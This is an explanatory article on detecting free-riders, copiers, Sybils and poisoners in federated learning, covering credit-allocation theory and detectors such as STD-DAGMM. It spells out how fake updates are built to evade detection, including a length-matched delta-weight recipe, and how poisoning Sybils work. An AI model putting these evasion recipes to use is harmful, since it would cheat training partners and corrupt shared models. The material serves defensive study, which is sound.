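# Detecting low-information and duplicate client updates in federated learning

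## Federated learning and the updates a server receives

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals, banks or laboratories. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind mobile phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but that people have reason to keep out of a data centre.

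Because federated learning keeps each client's data private, the server's operator cannot inspect the data or watch the training, and can judge a client only by the update it returns. Some clients return updates that add little or nothing to the model, because those clients had hardly any data, skipped the training or copied another client's update.

### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

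1. The server picks a sample of the clients that can take part. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current shared model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Usually this means stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small random batch of examples, shifts the model's parameters a little to reduce the error on that batch, and repeats.
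4. The server collects the results and combines them. It may drop slow clients once enough others have reported.
5. The server applies the combined change to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

A phone application repeats this for roughly 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 phones in each.

What a client sends after step 3 is its client update, or simply its update: the parameters after local training minus the parameters it received. The server's combination of these updates is the aggregate. The usual recipe is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced and which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, write in terms of updates:

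wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here wₜ is the shared model at the start of round t, Δₖ is client k's update, nₖ is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total over all clients in the round. A client with 600 of the round's 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.6.

The weights are justified because, if every client takes a single gradient step on all its data, the weighted average equals the step that one computer would take on the pooled data. In practice, to save communication, clients take many steps before they report, so the equality no longer holds exactly. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging can still work well if the clients start from the same model. Averaging two digit-recognition models with a shared starting point produced a model better than either original, while averaging two with different random starting points produced a bad one.

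The weak spot in the formula is nₖ, because clients report their own counts and the server cannot easily check them. If ten clients hold 100 examples each and one claims 300, its weight rises from 10% to 25%. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of false report on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They had 100 clients, drew ten per round, and let one client triple its count. Accuracy fell by 2.58% to 3.79%, depending on which of four federated algorithms they used. Fung and colleagues noted that a client can also raise its count without misreporting it, by cloning its own dataset.

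Some researchers therefore average the updates without weighting them by example count, as Nakamura (2026) does in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*. This removes the incentive to lie about the count, but a client with twelve examples then influences the model as much as a client with twelve thousand.

### Updates as vectors

An update is a vector with one entry for each parameter of the model. The two digit-reading networks in McMahan and colleagues' first experiments had 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which three US nuclear-security laboratories continued training Llama language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Nobody can judge such an update by reading its entries, so detection methods treat it as an arrow in a high-dimensional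 space and measure its length, position and direction.

The norm of an update is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The update (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. A client that returns the shared model unchanged sends a zero update, which has norm 0.

The Euclidean distance between two updates is the norm of their difference. The difference between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is (3, 4), so the distance is 5.

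Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their norms. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) this gives (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible value, because the second update is twice the first and so points in the same direction. Updates at right angles score 0, and updates in opposite directions score −1. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero update because the formula would divide by zero.

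Two updates that differ only in length can be far apart by distance but identical by cosine similarity. The better measure depends on what a client might fake. Fung and colleagues chose cosine similarity for their detector because an attacker can change an update's length at will, but changing its direction weakens the attack. They also noted that the length of an honest update depends on local settings such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. However, a measure that ignores length cannot reveal a client whose training hardly moved the model.

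### Why honest updates differ

Detection is harder because honest clients send different updates. Their updates would be similar if their data were independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each client's examples were random draws from one common pool, but real clients mostly hold non-IID data. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations. One described how CT scans differ between hospitals, in obvious ways such as their number and in subtle ones such as how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye.

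Avent and colleagues sort the differences between clients' data by what varies. The mix of labels can vary. For example, kangaroos appear almost only in photos from Australia and from zoos. The features can vary, because people write the same word with different slants. The same label can also have different features, such as parked cars that have snow on them in some regions. The same features can have different labels, because different people follow the same half-typed sentence with different next words. Finally, some clients have far more data than others.

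Unequal amounts of data alone seem fairly harmless. If the data are otherwise IID and the server knows the true counts, the expected aggregate equals the update from the pooled data, as *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) explains. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) found that unequal amounts had no effect on the final model's performance. When only the amounts differ, the clients' datasets resemble one another, and one client can supply much the same information as all of them together. Honest clients can therefore send redundant updates without copying.

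Honest clients can send conflicting updates when their labels are skewed. In a baseline test by Fung and colleagues, ten clients trained a classifier for handwritten digits, and each client held examples of a single digit. A client with only 1s lowers its error by making the model predict "1" more often and every other digit less often. The client with only 7s does the same for "7", so the two updates partly cancel. The shared model still learned to recognise 96.5% of the 1s and 90.2% of the other digits.

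Local training widens the gap between clients, because each further step can let a client's copy of the model drift towards what suits its own data best. One measure of the spread is gradient dissimilarity, which *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) defines as the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient and the mean of those gradients. For the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4), the mean is (3, 0), each gradient is 4 away from it, and the dissimilarity is 16. Random batch selection adds to the spread, since two clients with identical data still draw different batches.

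Many defences assume that honest updates sit close together. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) warns that when the data are very uneven, honest updates may look like outliers, and malicious ones become harder to spot. Discarding unusual updates can also discard useful ones. In a second project that Kotevska and colleagues describe, four US supercomputer sites fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on chemistry, and each site had its own group of tasks, such as reactions at one and property prediction at another. Because the sites' data differed, they gained from training together, and over eight rounds the shared model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37, consistently better than any site managed alone.

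### Five clients a server may want to find

A client with little data trains as asked and wants a better model than it could build alone. Its update is noisy, but federated averaging gives it a small weight, so it does little harm to training. The main objection to such a client is about fairness. Clients with the least or poorest data often gain the most from the shared model, according to Kuo and colleagues, and partnerships tend to form between organisations of similar size for that reason. But a small client may hold the only data on some region or disease, and a filter that removed the client would lose that data.

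A free-rider submits made-up updates without training, to get the finished model or a share of any reward. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, saw the danger mainly in fields where data is scarce and a trained model has high commercial value. Some free-riders have no data or computing power to contribute, while others have both but prefer not to use them. Nakamura also includes clients that begin honestly but start free-riding later, when budgets shrink or a partner becomes a competitor.

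Free-riding is unfair to honest clients and slows training. If free-riders with 30% of the total weight return zero updates, the aggregate is 70% as long as the honest clients' own average. In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) put up to five free-riders among ten clients and found that the shared model converged more slowly, which leaves the honest clients to do the work of the extra rounds. Free-riders can also send subtler fake updates than zeros, and these need their own detectors.

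To save computation, a copier sends another client's update as its own, often with added noise to hide the copying. The victim's data then counts twice, and the copier's data isn't used. Li, Shao and colleagues (2020) analysed this in *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL) with Lazy Clients*, for a system without a central server in which every client downloads all the others' models before combining them. They derived an upper limit on the final error in which the damage from copying grows in proportion to the copiers' share of all clients, while the added noise matters less. Copying is harder with an ordinary server because clients see the shared model but never each other's updates, so a copier would need an accomplice or a leak.

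Sybils are multiple client identities controlled by one party, which uses them to gain excess weight or collect several shares of a reward. A plain average offers no protection because each new identity adds an update that counts in full. Fung and colleagues started with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and added Sybils that held images of 1s labeled as 7s. With one Sybil, the final model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s; with two, it misclassified 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two Sybils were enough because they outweighed the single honest client that held all the genuine 1s.

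Those Sybils were also poisoners. A poisoner sends updates that damage the shared model or plant unwanted behaviour in it, for example through false labels or a backdoor, which is a secret pattern in the input that triggers the attacker's chosen answer. It may work alone or through Sybils. A poisoned update can change the model a lot, so it is not necessarily low-information in the sense of having no effect. A free-rider, by contrast, hopes to use the model and would rather not disturb it. As Fraboni et al. and Recasens et al. both point out, defences that look for disruptive outliers are therefore poorly suited to free-riders.

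### A few organisations or many phones

The setting affects how likely each of these clients is and what a server can do about it. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo federated learning, which runs between organisations or data centres, from cross-device federated learning, which runs on phones and other small devices.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
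| Identity | the server can address each client by name | no client identifiers |
| Participation | a client may join every round | a client will likely join only once per task |
| Reliability | almost always available | 5% or more of a round's clients drop out |

Free-riding is mainly a concern in cross-silo projects, where partners may compete for the same customers and each may fear that its data will help a rival who contributes less and receives the same model. At present, these projects rely mostly on contracts. All of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees reported that their projects run under contracts, which cover matters such as the training protocol, the expected data and penalties for violations, and every deployment had one trusted coordinator. Only one interviewee had seen anyone estimate clients' contributions in a real-world setting, and there academic researchers did it on a separate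 system. A contract gives a cheated partner a way to retaliate but does not show whether the training took place, which is why Nakamura argues for technical detection. The same few named clients return round after round, so the server can compare each client's updates with its earlier ones. But a group of, say, five hospitals with very different patients gives it little basis for deciding what a normal update looks like.

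*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, Apple and Meta have all built production cross-device systems, which train models on users' phones. Users have little to gain from faking an update, because the training runs in the background and they can receive the improved keyboard whether or not their own phone took part. Sybils and poisoners remain a concern, because one party may control many devices or accounts. The checks are also weaker. Without client identifiers, the server cannot build up a history, so a test has to work on the updates of a single round. Daly and colleagues say that even verifying client-side work is difficult. Where a system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, the server cannot inspect individual updates.

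## What it means for an update to carry information

An update can carry information in three senses. It can be evidence of training, meaning that someone must have run the training program on real data to produce it. It can be new, meaning that it contains something the round's other updates lack. Or it can be useful, meaning that applying it improves the shared model.

Which sense matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that suspects a partner of free-riding wants evidence that the partner trained, and an honest partner whose update did not help has still done what it agreed to do. An operator who wants to run the next round with fewer clients needs to know which updates are new. Anyone who pays for a better model wants to know which updates improve it.

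The senses also depend on different facts. Whether a client trained depends only on that client. Novelty depends on who else took part, so the same update can be new in one round and redundant in another. Usefulness depends on the other updates, the current model and the data used to test it.

### Five hard cases

| Update | Evidence of training? | New? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | Yes, but only as geometry | No, usually harmful |
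| Honest client near convergence | Yes, but faint | Barely | Barely |
| Client with rare data | Yes | Yes | Depends on the test data and the stage of training |
| Exact copy of a good update | Yes, but of someone else's training | No | Yes alone, little beside the original |
| Client with ample but ordinary data | Yes | Little | Yes alone, little beside the others |

An update can be novel without being informative, as random noise is. In a model with 199,210 parameters, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any honest update is typically about 0.002 in size (one divided by the square root of the number of parameters). Noise is therefore almost at right angles to every other update in the round, and a purely geometric test would rank it as the most novel. But it reflects nobody's data, and it harms the model. In *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning*,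 Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict clicks on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, and its performance dropped substantially when a quarter of the clients sent random numbers.

Near convergence, an honest client whose data the shared model already fits can train for an hour and return almost the same zero update that a free-rider submits without training. Much of what remains in the honest client's update comes from the random choice of batches. With non-IID data, the shared model can also converge while clients that each hold a single class keep sending large updates that cancel out in the aggregate.

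A client that trains properly on rare data sends something new, but the measured usefulness of its update depends heavily on the test set. Suppose a rare disease makes up 2% of the test images and the model recognises none of them. An update that raises this to 80% improves overall accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, and if the test set has no images of the disease, the measured gain is zero. The usefulness of a client's updates also depends on when the server includes them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, simulated 50 clients, one of which held all the examples of one class. Training converged faster when the server picked this client often at the start and less often later, but including it in every round did harm in the long run.

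An exact copy of a good update contains the same evidence of training as the original, so no test of that vector alone can identify the copier. If the server applied only the copy, the model would improve exactly as much as it would from the original. The copy adds no information when the server already has the original, but it does change the average. If two clients send (3, 0) and (0, 3), the unweighted average is (1.5, 1.5). If a third client then sends a copy of the first update, the average becomes (2, 1). Whether this helps depends on whether the copied client deserved more weight.

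A client with 10,000 ordinary photos could train a decent model by itself, but if nineteen others hold similar photos, the global model would be hardly any worse without it. Its update may closely resemble theirs, much as a disguised copy would. Unlike a copy, though, its update comes from a fresh, independent sample, so including it in the average reduces the noise in the aggregate.

### Dividing the credit for duplicated data

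Copies and ordinary data both raise the question of who should get the credit when several clients supply the same thing. The usual answer comes from game theory. The Shapley value takes every order in which the clients could join, notes how much the value of the group rises when a given client joins, and averages that rise over all the orders. For client i among n clients, this comes to

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

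where S runs over all groups of the other clients, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is what the group achieves together, such as the accuracy of the model it can train. The difference in the last bracket is the client's marginal contribution to S.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, showed that a participant can increase its share of the credit by duplicating its data. Suppose A and B hold identical data worth 1 in total, and each is credited with its average contribution over all joining orders. Whoever joins first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 1/2. If A registers a second identity with the same data, each of the three identities comes first in two of the six orders and gets 1/3. A then gets 2/3 in total and B gets 1/3, although the model is no better than before. With k extra identities, A's share is (k + 1)/(k + 2), so nine would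 bring it to 10/11.

The simpler leave-one-out value is the value of the whole group minus the value of the group without the client in question. Extra identities get a value of 0 because the model is just as good without any one of them, but so does the original. Even before A cheats, removing A leaves B's identical data in place, so both honest owners get 0 for data that is worth 1. Agarwal and colleagues reject the leave-one-out value for this reason.

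Any rule that pays equal amounts for equal contributions and hands out the whole sum has this problem, whatever its formula. If A, A's second identity and B contribute exactly the same, each must receive a third, so A gets two thirds. To stop A from gaining, a rule has to leave some of the money unpaid, make identities costly, or find out which identities are copies.

### The replication theorem

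Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, worked out when copying pays. They call a payment rule replication robust if a player who splits into several identities, each with the same data, never collects more in total than it did as one. Their theorem has two conditions:

- The game is submodular, which means diminishing returns: a player's marginal contribution to a group never grows when the group gets larger.
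- Replicas are redundant: an identity adds nothing to a group that already contains another identity with the same data.

Under these conditions the Shapley value is not replication robust. As the copier adds identities, its total never falls and approaches v({i}), the value of the copier's data on its own. The leave-one-out value is robust, and so is the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions over all groups of other players with equal weight. Under both, the copier's total goes to zero as the number of identities grows.

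Han and colleagues illustrate this with three players, one of whom contributes 3 if it joins first, 2 on average if it joins second, and 1 if it joins last. The table uses their formulas to calculate that player's total payment as the player adds identities.

| Extra identities | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| More and more | approaches 3 | approaches 0 | 0 |

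The Shapley total rises because each extra identity gives the player another chance at an early place in the order, where contributions are largest. With one identity, the player has a 1/3 chance of coming before both of the other two players. With two, the chance that at least one identity comes before both rises to 1/2, and later copies bring smaller gains than the first.

Adding noise to the copies does not help the copier much. If each noisy copy adds at most ε to a group that already contains another copy, and the noise does not change the copy's value to the other players, then the copier gains at most ε more per identity than it would with exact copies.

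The Banzhaf value's robustness is limited, as the example of A and B shows. At first each gets 1/2. After A adds an identity, each of the three identities gets 1/4, so A still has 1/2 in total but B drops to 1/4. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, therefore call such rules only weakly robust, since a spiteful participant can still use copies to cut a rival's reward. A more practical problem is that the payments now add up to 3/4, so if the server scales them up to spend a fixed budget of 1, A again receives 2/3.

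Falconer and colleagues prove a stricter guarantee for markets in which sellers supply input variables to a regression model, namely that copying changes nobody's reward. Their proof relies on copies being noisier than the original, so that the fitted model gives them zero weight. Federated averaging has no comparable step for distinguishing a noisy copy from its original.

### How far the theorem applies to federated learning

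Han and colleagues tested their conditions on pooled data, using a tabular dataset of forest types and two image datasets. Average marginal contributions shrank as groups grew, and the copier's share under the Shapley value rose in every setting they tried. The leave-one-out value was erratic because it depends on a single comparison, which the randomness of training can easily obscure.

When a server averages updates, replicas are not strictly redundant unless the server removes them first, because a copied update shifts the aggregate, as the example with (3, 0) and (0, 3) shows. Diminishing returns can also fail, because a client's contribution can grow with the group. For example, a client that holds only images of the digit 1 trains, by itself, a model that always answers "1" and does no better than guessing. Added to nine clients that hold the other digits, it lets the model recognise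 the 1s, which are a tenth of all the images. If replicas were still redundant, extra identities would lower this client's Shapley total, because the first copy would tend to join earlier, when the client's data adds least. Copying therefore most benefits clients with ordinary data that is valuable on its own.

Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, instead make identities costly by requiring each one to submit its own prediction task and pay a fee for the improvement it gets. These fees offset what the copies earn. They also assume that duplicated data leaves the model unchanged, but they assume that data becomes more valuable when combined with other data, whereas Han and colleagues assume diminishing returns. Agarwal and colleagues keep the Shapley value and reduce it for data that resembles other data.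 As Falconer and colleagues point out, this also penalises honest owners whose data is naturally similar to other data, such as ordinary photos.

Rare data scores low under the Shapley value for another reason. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, a client that alone held a class received a below-average value early in training and a roughly average one later, although it had far more data than the others. They call this unfair because they expect credit to follow the amount of data, which not everyone would accept. Their simulations are better evidence than their proof, which defines a client's influence as the loss with the client minus the loss without it, so that a low score would indicate a helpful client. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) addresses the problem by computing a separate Shapley value for each class, so that good performance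 on common classes cannot hide a contribution to a rare one.

All these values also assume that clients train honestly. The server may ask a group of clients to train again without certain data to measure how well they do, and a client can cheat in those extra runs. In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) had a client train badly whenever a poor result would make its missing data look important, and train on improved data whenever a good result would raise its score. This increased the client's Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-one-out value by four orders of magnitude. A measure of usefulness can therefore fail because the server has no evidence of training.

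### Agreement as a sign of quality

Because retraining takes a lot of compute and good test data is scarce, some methods score the updates themselves. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) scores each update on its own by its spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly the update spreads over many directions. More often, these methods compare each update with the others and treat agreement as a sign of quality.

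The simplest comparison is cosine similarity to the aggregate. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that the aggregate is an unreliable reference because it may already contain malicious or poor updates. In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) object that a redundant client can earn a large reward because its update points the same way as everyone else's, while a hospital with rare cases looks like an outlier. They tested how well various scores identified such valuable outliers in a set of chest X-rays, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score not based on the Shapley value reached 0.65. Their own method reached 0.988, but it needs a trusted test set. It groups clients with similar updates, estimates a Shapley value for each group, and divides that value among the members. A client can still benefit from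 copying another member of its group, since members with identical updates get equal shares.

Lv and colleagues proposed a more elaborate score, pairwise correlated agreement, that needs no test data. They abbreviate it PCA, which is confusing because PCA normally stands for principal component analysis, an unrelated technique for finding the directions along which data varies most. Their method builds on peer prediction, a way of paying people for honest answers when nobody knows the right ones: it checks whether one person's answers help to predict another's. Here the "answers" are the entries of an update. The score takes shape as follows:

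1. The server rounds every entry to one of a few levels, such as eight.
2. For each pair of clients, it counts how often level a in one update coincides with level b in the other at the same parameter. It then subtracts the frequency that chance alone would produce: Δ(a, b) = P(a, b) − P(a)P(b).
3. It picks a parameter and gives the client 1 point if the two clients' levels there have a positive Δ.
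4. It picks two different parameters, one from each client, and takes 1 point away if those levels have a positive Δ. This removes credit for agreement that has nothing to do with the particular parameter.
5. It averages the result over many parameters and several randomly chosen peers.

The server estimates Δ on half of the parameters and uses it to score the other half, so a level that occurs only once cannot raise the score by matching itself.

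Suppose, for example, that there are only two levels, plus and minus, which are equally common, and that two honest clients agree on 70% of parameters. Then Δ(+, +) = 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so matching signs count as agreement. An honest client earns a point 70% of the time and loses one 50% of the time, so its average score is 0.2. A client that sends independent noise earns a point half the time and loses one half the time, so its average score is 0.

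Lv and colleagues used the scores to weight the average and tested the method on handwritten digits with 20 clients per round. When up to 20% of clients sent noise, those clients got almost no weight, compared with 5% each under ordinary averaging. At 50%, they regained some weight because an honest client's peers were often sending noise. With no cheating clients, accuracy was 94.2%, against 94.6% for federated averaging.

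Lv and colleagues did not test copies, but the arithmetic suggests that copying would raise a client's score. A copy agrees with its original on every parameter, which gives that pair a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the example, and it agrees with everyone else as well as the original does. If a copier joins 20 honest clients, the original and the copy each average 0.215 over their 20 peers, slightly more than the 0.2 that each honest client averaged before. Sybils could outscore honest clients even without a good update to copy, and with well under half of the clients. If seven of 20 clients send the same random vector, each scores 0.5 with the other six and 0 with the rest, an average of 0.158, while the 13 honest clients average only 0.126.

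When rare data makes a client's update harder to predict from the other clients' updates, the client gets less credit. If the client agrees with its peers on 55% of parameters instead of 70%, its score drops from 0.2 to 0.05, and at 50% the method cannot distinguish the update from noise. The digit experiment does not show how serious this problem is, because although each client held only a few digits, many clients held each digit, so no client's data was irreplaceable.

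Systematic disagreement does not lower the score. A client that reverses every sign in its update agrees with its honest peers on 30% of parameters. The server then finds that opposite signs are correlated for this pair, counts them as agreement, and computes a score of 0.2 again, although the reversed update pushes the model the wrong way. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) describes a related vulnerability to flipped labels in the original correlated-agreement method and removes it by no longer estimating Δ. Honest reporting then earns the highest expected reward if clients' reports satisfy a correlation condition and fewer than half of the clients deviate.

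## Updates made without training, and how they are detected

A free-rider has to send a vector that looks like the result of training. It can build one without any data because every client receives the shared model. The table lists the main types of made-up update, where wₜ is the shared model in round t.

| Made-up update | What the free-rider sends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero update | all zeros | its norm is exactly 0 |
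| Random update | each entry drawn evenly from −R to R | the free-rider must guess R |
| Delta-weight update | wₜ − wₜ₋₁ | several free-riders send identical vectors |
| Noisy delta-weight update | wₜ − wₜ₋₁ plus Gaussian noise | the noise must have the right size |
| Scaled noise | Gaussian noise with standard deviation σt^(−γ) | it shares no direction with honest updates |

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the random update and the delta-weight update, with and without added noise. A delta-weight update is convincing because it copies the shared model's last change, which is the average of real updates from the previous round. The model changes slowly after the first few rounds, so this average still points in roughly the right direction. Adding noise lets several free-riders use the method without sending identical vectors.

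Fraboni and colleagues proposed scaled noise, in which the free-rider returns the shared model plus noise, so its update is only noise. The free-rider sets the noise's initial standard deviation, σ, to match the spread of the entries in the shared model's first change. In round t, it divides the noise by t^γ because honest updates also tend to shrink as the model improves. With γ = 1, the noise in round 10 is a tenth of its size in round 1.

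### Why the final model survives

Fraboni and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training with free-riders still converges in expectation to the model the honest clients would have reached alone.

Their proof follows one parameter at a time. It treats client k's loss as a parabola with its lowest point at w*ₖ and curvature rₖ, and it assumes that the random choice of batches adds Gaussian noise of constant size to the gradient. Local training then behaves like an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which describes a particle that a spring pulls towards a fixed point while random knocks push it about. After sₖ steps with learning rate λ, the client returns

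w*ₖ + aₖ(wₜ − w*ₖ) + noise, where aₖ = e^(−λrₖsₖ)

The factor aₖ is the fraction of the client's starting distance from its own best value that remains after training. With λ = 0.1, rₖ = 1 and 20 steps, aₖ is e^(−2), or about 0.14, so the client covers 86% of that distance.

Now suppose that free-riders hold a share q of the total weight and send zero updates. If hₜ is the weighted average of what the honest clients return, the server computes

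wₜ₊₁ = (1 − q)hₜ + q wₜ

The expected model stops moving when hₜ equals wₜ on average. This condition does not contain q, so the free-riders slow training without changing where it ends. If the honest clients alone would leave a fraction a of the remaining distance after each round, the fraction with free-riders is b = (1 − q)a + q.

The table shows this for a = 0.5. Its last column gives q²φ² / (1 − b²), the long-run variance added to the shared model by a single free-rider's noise, which is independent in each round and has constant variance φ².

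| Free-rider's share of the weight | Distance left after each round | Rounds to remove 99% of the distance | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 7 | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | 8 | 0.01 φ² |
| 50% | 75% | about 16 | 0.57 φ² |
| 90% | 95% | 90 | 8.3 φ² |

A free-rider sets its own share by the number of examples it declares. Declaring more examples raises the variance because the server gives the free-rider's noise more weight and later rounds remove less of the noise from earlier ones. A cautious free-rider therefore declares a small dataset. It also lets its noise fade, because the variance vanishes if both its noise and the honest clients' noise shrink to zero, as Fraboni and colleagues showed.

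In their theorem, the variance also grows with the declared sample size when free-riders send plain zeros, which is doubtful. Zero updates add no noise, and they turn the shared model into a running average of the honest clients' recent results, which should make it steadier. The variance grows in the formula because the formula omits the randomness of a term that depends on the run with only honest clients. In the experiments, the peaks in the training loss were smaller with free-riders than without.

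The proof's assumptions hold only roughly for a neural network, so the experiments matter. Fraboni and colleagues combined five honest clients with one, five or 45 free-riders, each of which declared an average-sized dataset. One task was to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Final accuracy stayed within the range of 30 runs with only honest clients, whether the free-riders sent zeros or noise. With 45 free-riders, the loss fell so slowly that training did not reach the optimum in the rounds available. This did not show in the accuracy, which had levelled off early in training.

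### Why a made-up update need not be an outlier

A made-up update can lie closer to the centre of the round's updates than the honest ones. Suppose ten honest updates each have length 1 and a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.2. Averaging cancels much of what they do not share, so their average has length √0.28, or about 0.53. Each honest update is 0.85 away from this average, while a zero update is only 0.53 away. A delta-weight update may be closer still, since it is last round's average.

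The zero update is also closer to the honest updates (a distance of 1) than they are to each other (1.26). A filter such as Krum, which keeps updates that lie near many others, would therefore favour the free-rider's update.

In this example, what gives the delta-weight update away is its length, which is about half that of an honest update. Zhu and colleagues (2021) found a way to hide this, which Recasens and colleagues describe. If g is the last aggregate, n the number of clients and c the average cosine similarity between honest updates, the free-rider adds noise of length

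‖g‖ × √(n² / (n + (n² − n)c) − 1)

In the example this comes to 0.85. The noise is almost at right angles to g, so by Pythagoras the sum has length √(0.28 + 0.72) = 1, the same as an honest update. This length-matched delta-weight update was the hardest to detect of the three types of fake that Recasens and colleagues tested.

### STD-DAGMM: learning what normal updates look like

Lin and colleagues proposed the first detector for free-riders. They began with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. They expected it to learn to rebuild ordinary updates well and unusual ones badly. But when a free-rider sent random entries between −0.0001 and 0.0001, the autoencoder rebuilt its update more accurately than any other client's, probably because such small numbers are easy to reproduce.

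They then tried DAGMM, an existing anomaly detector that combines an autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of bell-shaped clusters. DAGMM caught the random updates but missed some delta-weight updates. Their own version, STD-DAGMM, adds the standard deviation of the update's entries:

1. The server flattens each update into one long vector.
2. The autoencoder compresses the vector and rebuilds it.
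3. The server computes the Euclidean and cosine distances between the original and the rebuilt vector, as well as the standard deviation of the original's entries.
4. A second network fits a Gaussian mixture to the codes and these three numbers across all clients.
5. Each client receives an "energy", which is high if its combination of values is improbable under the mixture. The server flags the clients with the highest energy.

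The standard deviation helps when the server scales down the aggregate with its own learning rate before applying it. With a server learning rate of 0.3, the shared model moves by only 30% of the average update, so a delta-weight update is too small. DAGMM missed this update in round 5, but STD-DAGMM caught it. The standard deviation would not have been enough by itself, because with a server learning rate of 1, the free-rider's value mostly overlapped with the honest clients' values for the first ten rounds, and the rest of the detector had to separate them.

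In these tests, 100 clients trained a small network on handwritten digits. With one free-rider among them, STD-DAGMM gave that client the highest energy, even when it sent a noisy delta-weight update that DAGMM failed to distinguish from honest ones. But when there were 20 free-riders, no threshold separated them all from the honest clients, and detection got worse as their number rose.

In one test, client sampling helped the server detect free-riders. Because clients joined only some of the rounds, a free-rider's last two copies of the shared model were several rounds apart. The difference between them was therefore much larger than an honest update, and both DAGMM and STD-DAGMM detected all 20 free-riders.

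Later tests of STD-DAGMM were less favourable. Recasens and colleagues ran it with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and measured its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged clients that are free-riders) and recall (the share of free-riders that are flagged). A score of 1 means no errors. With ten free-riders the score was between 0.29 and 0.71, depending on the type of fake update, and with 40 it was at most 0.05. Nakamura also found the method unstable, possibly because he trained the detector on honest updates and then redistributed the data among the clients, which changed what honest updates looked like.

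### Counting which weights change

A free-rider can imitate the result of training more easily than the steps that lead to it. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes that each client keep a record of its training, called weight evolving frequency. The client keeps a count, starting at zero, for each weight in the network's second-to-last layer. After each local iteration, it computes the average change in the layer's weights and adds 1 to the count of every weight that changed by more than the average. If four weights change by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.3, and only the fourth weight's count goes up.

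The client uploads the table with its update. For each client, the server computes three values: the table's Euclidean distance from the other clients' tables, its cosine similarity to them, and its average count. The server measures how far each value is from the mean across clients, rescales the three deviations and adds them up. It flags every client whose total is within 0.05 of the highest. This rule flags at least one client in every round, even if all clients are honest.

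The server also trains two shared models, one from each group's updates, so that the flagged clients do not receive the honest group's model. Chen and colleagues therefore measured success by the best accuracy free-riders could obtain. In a test with ten clients on handwritten digits, a single free-rider that sent delta-weight updates obtained a model with 98.05% accuracy under plain averaging and 9.52% under their defence. The server usually identified random updates and scaled noise in the first round, and delta-weight updates in the third.

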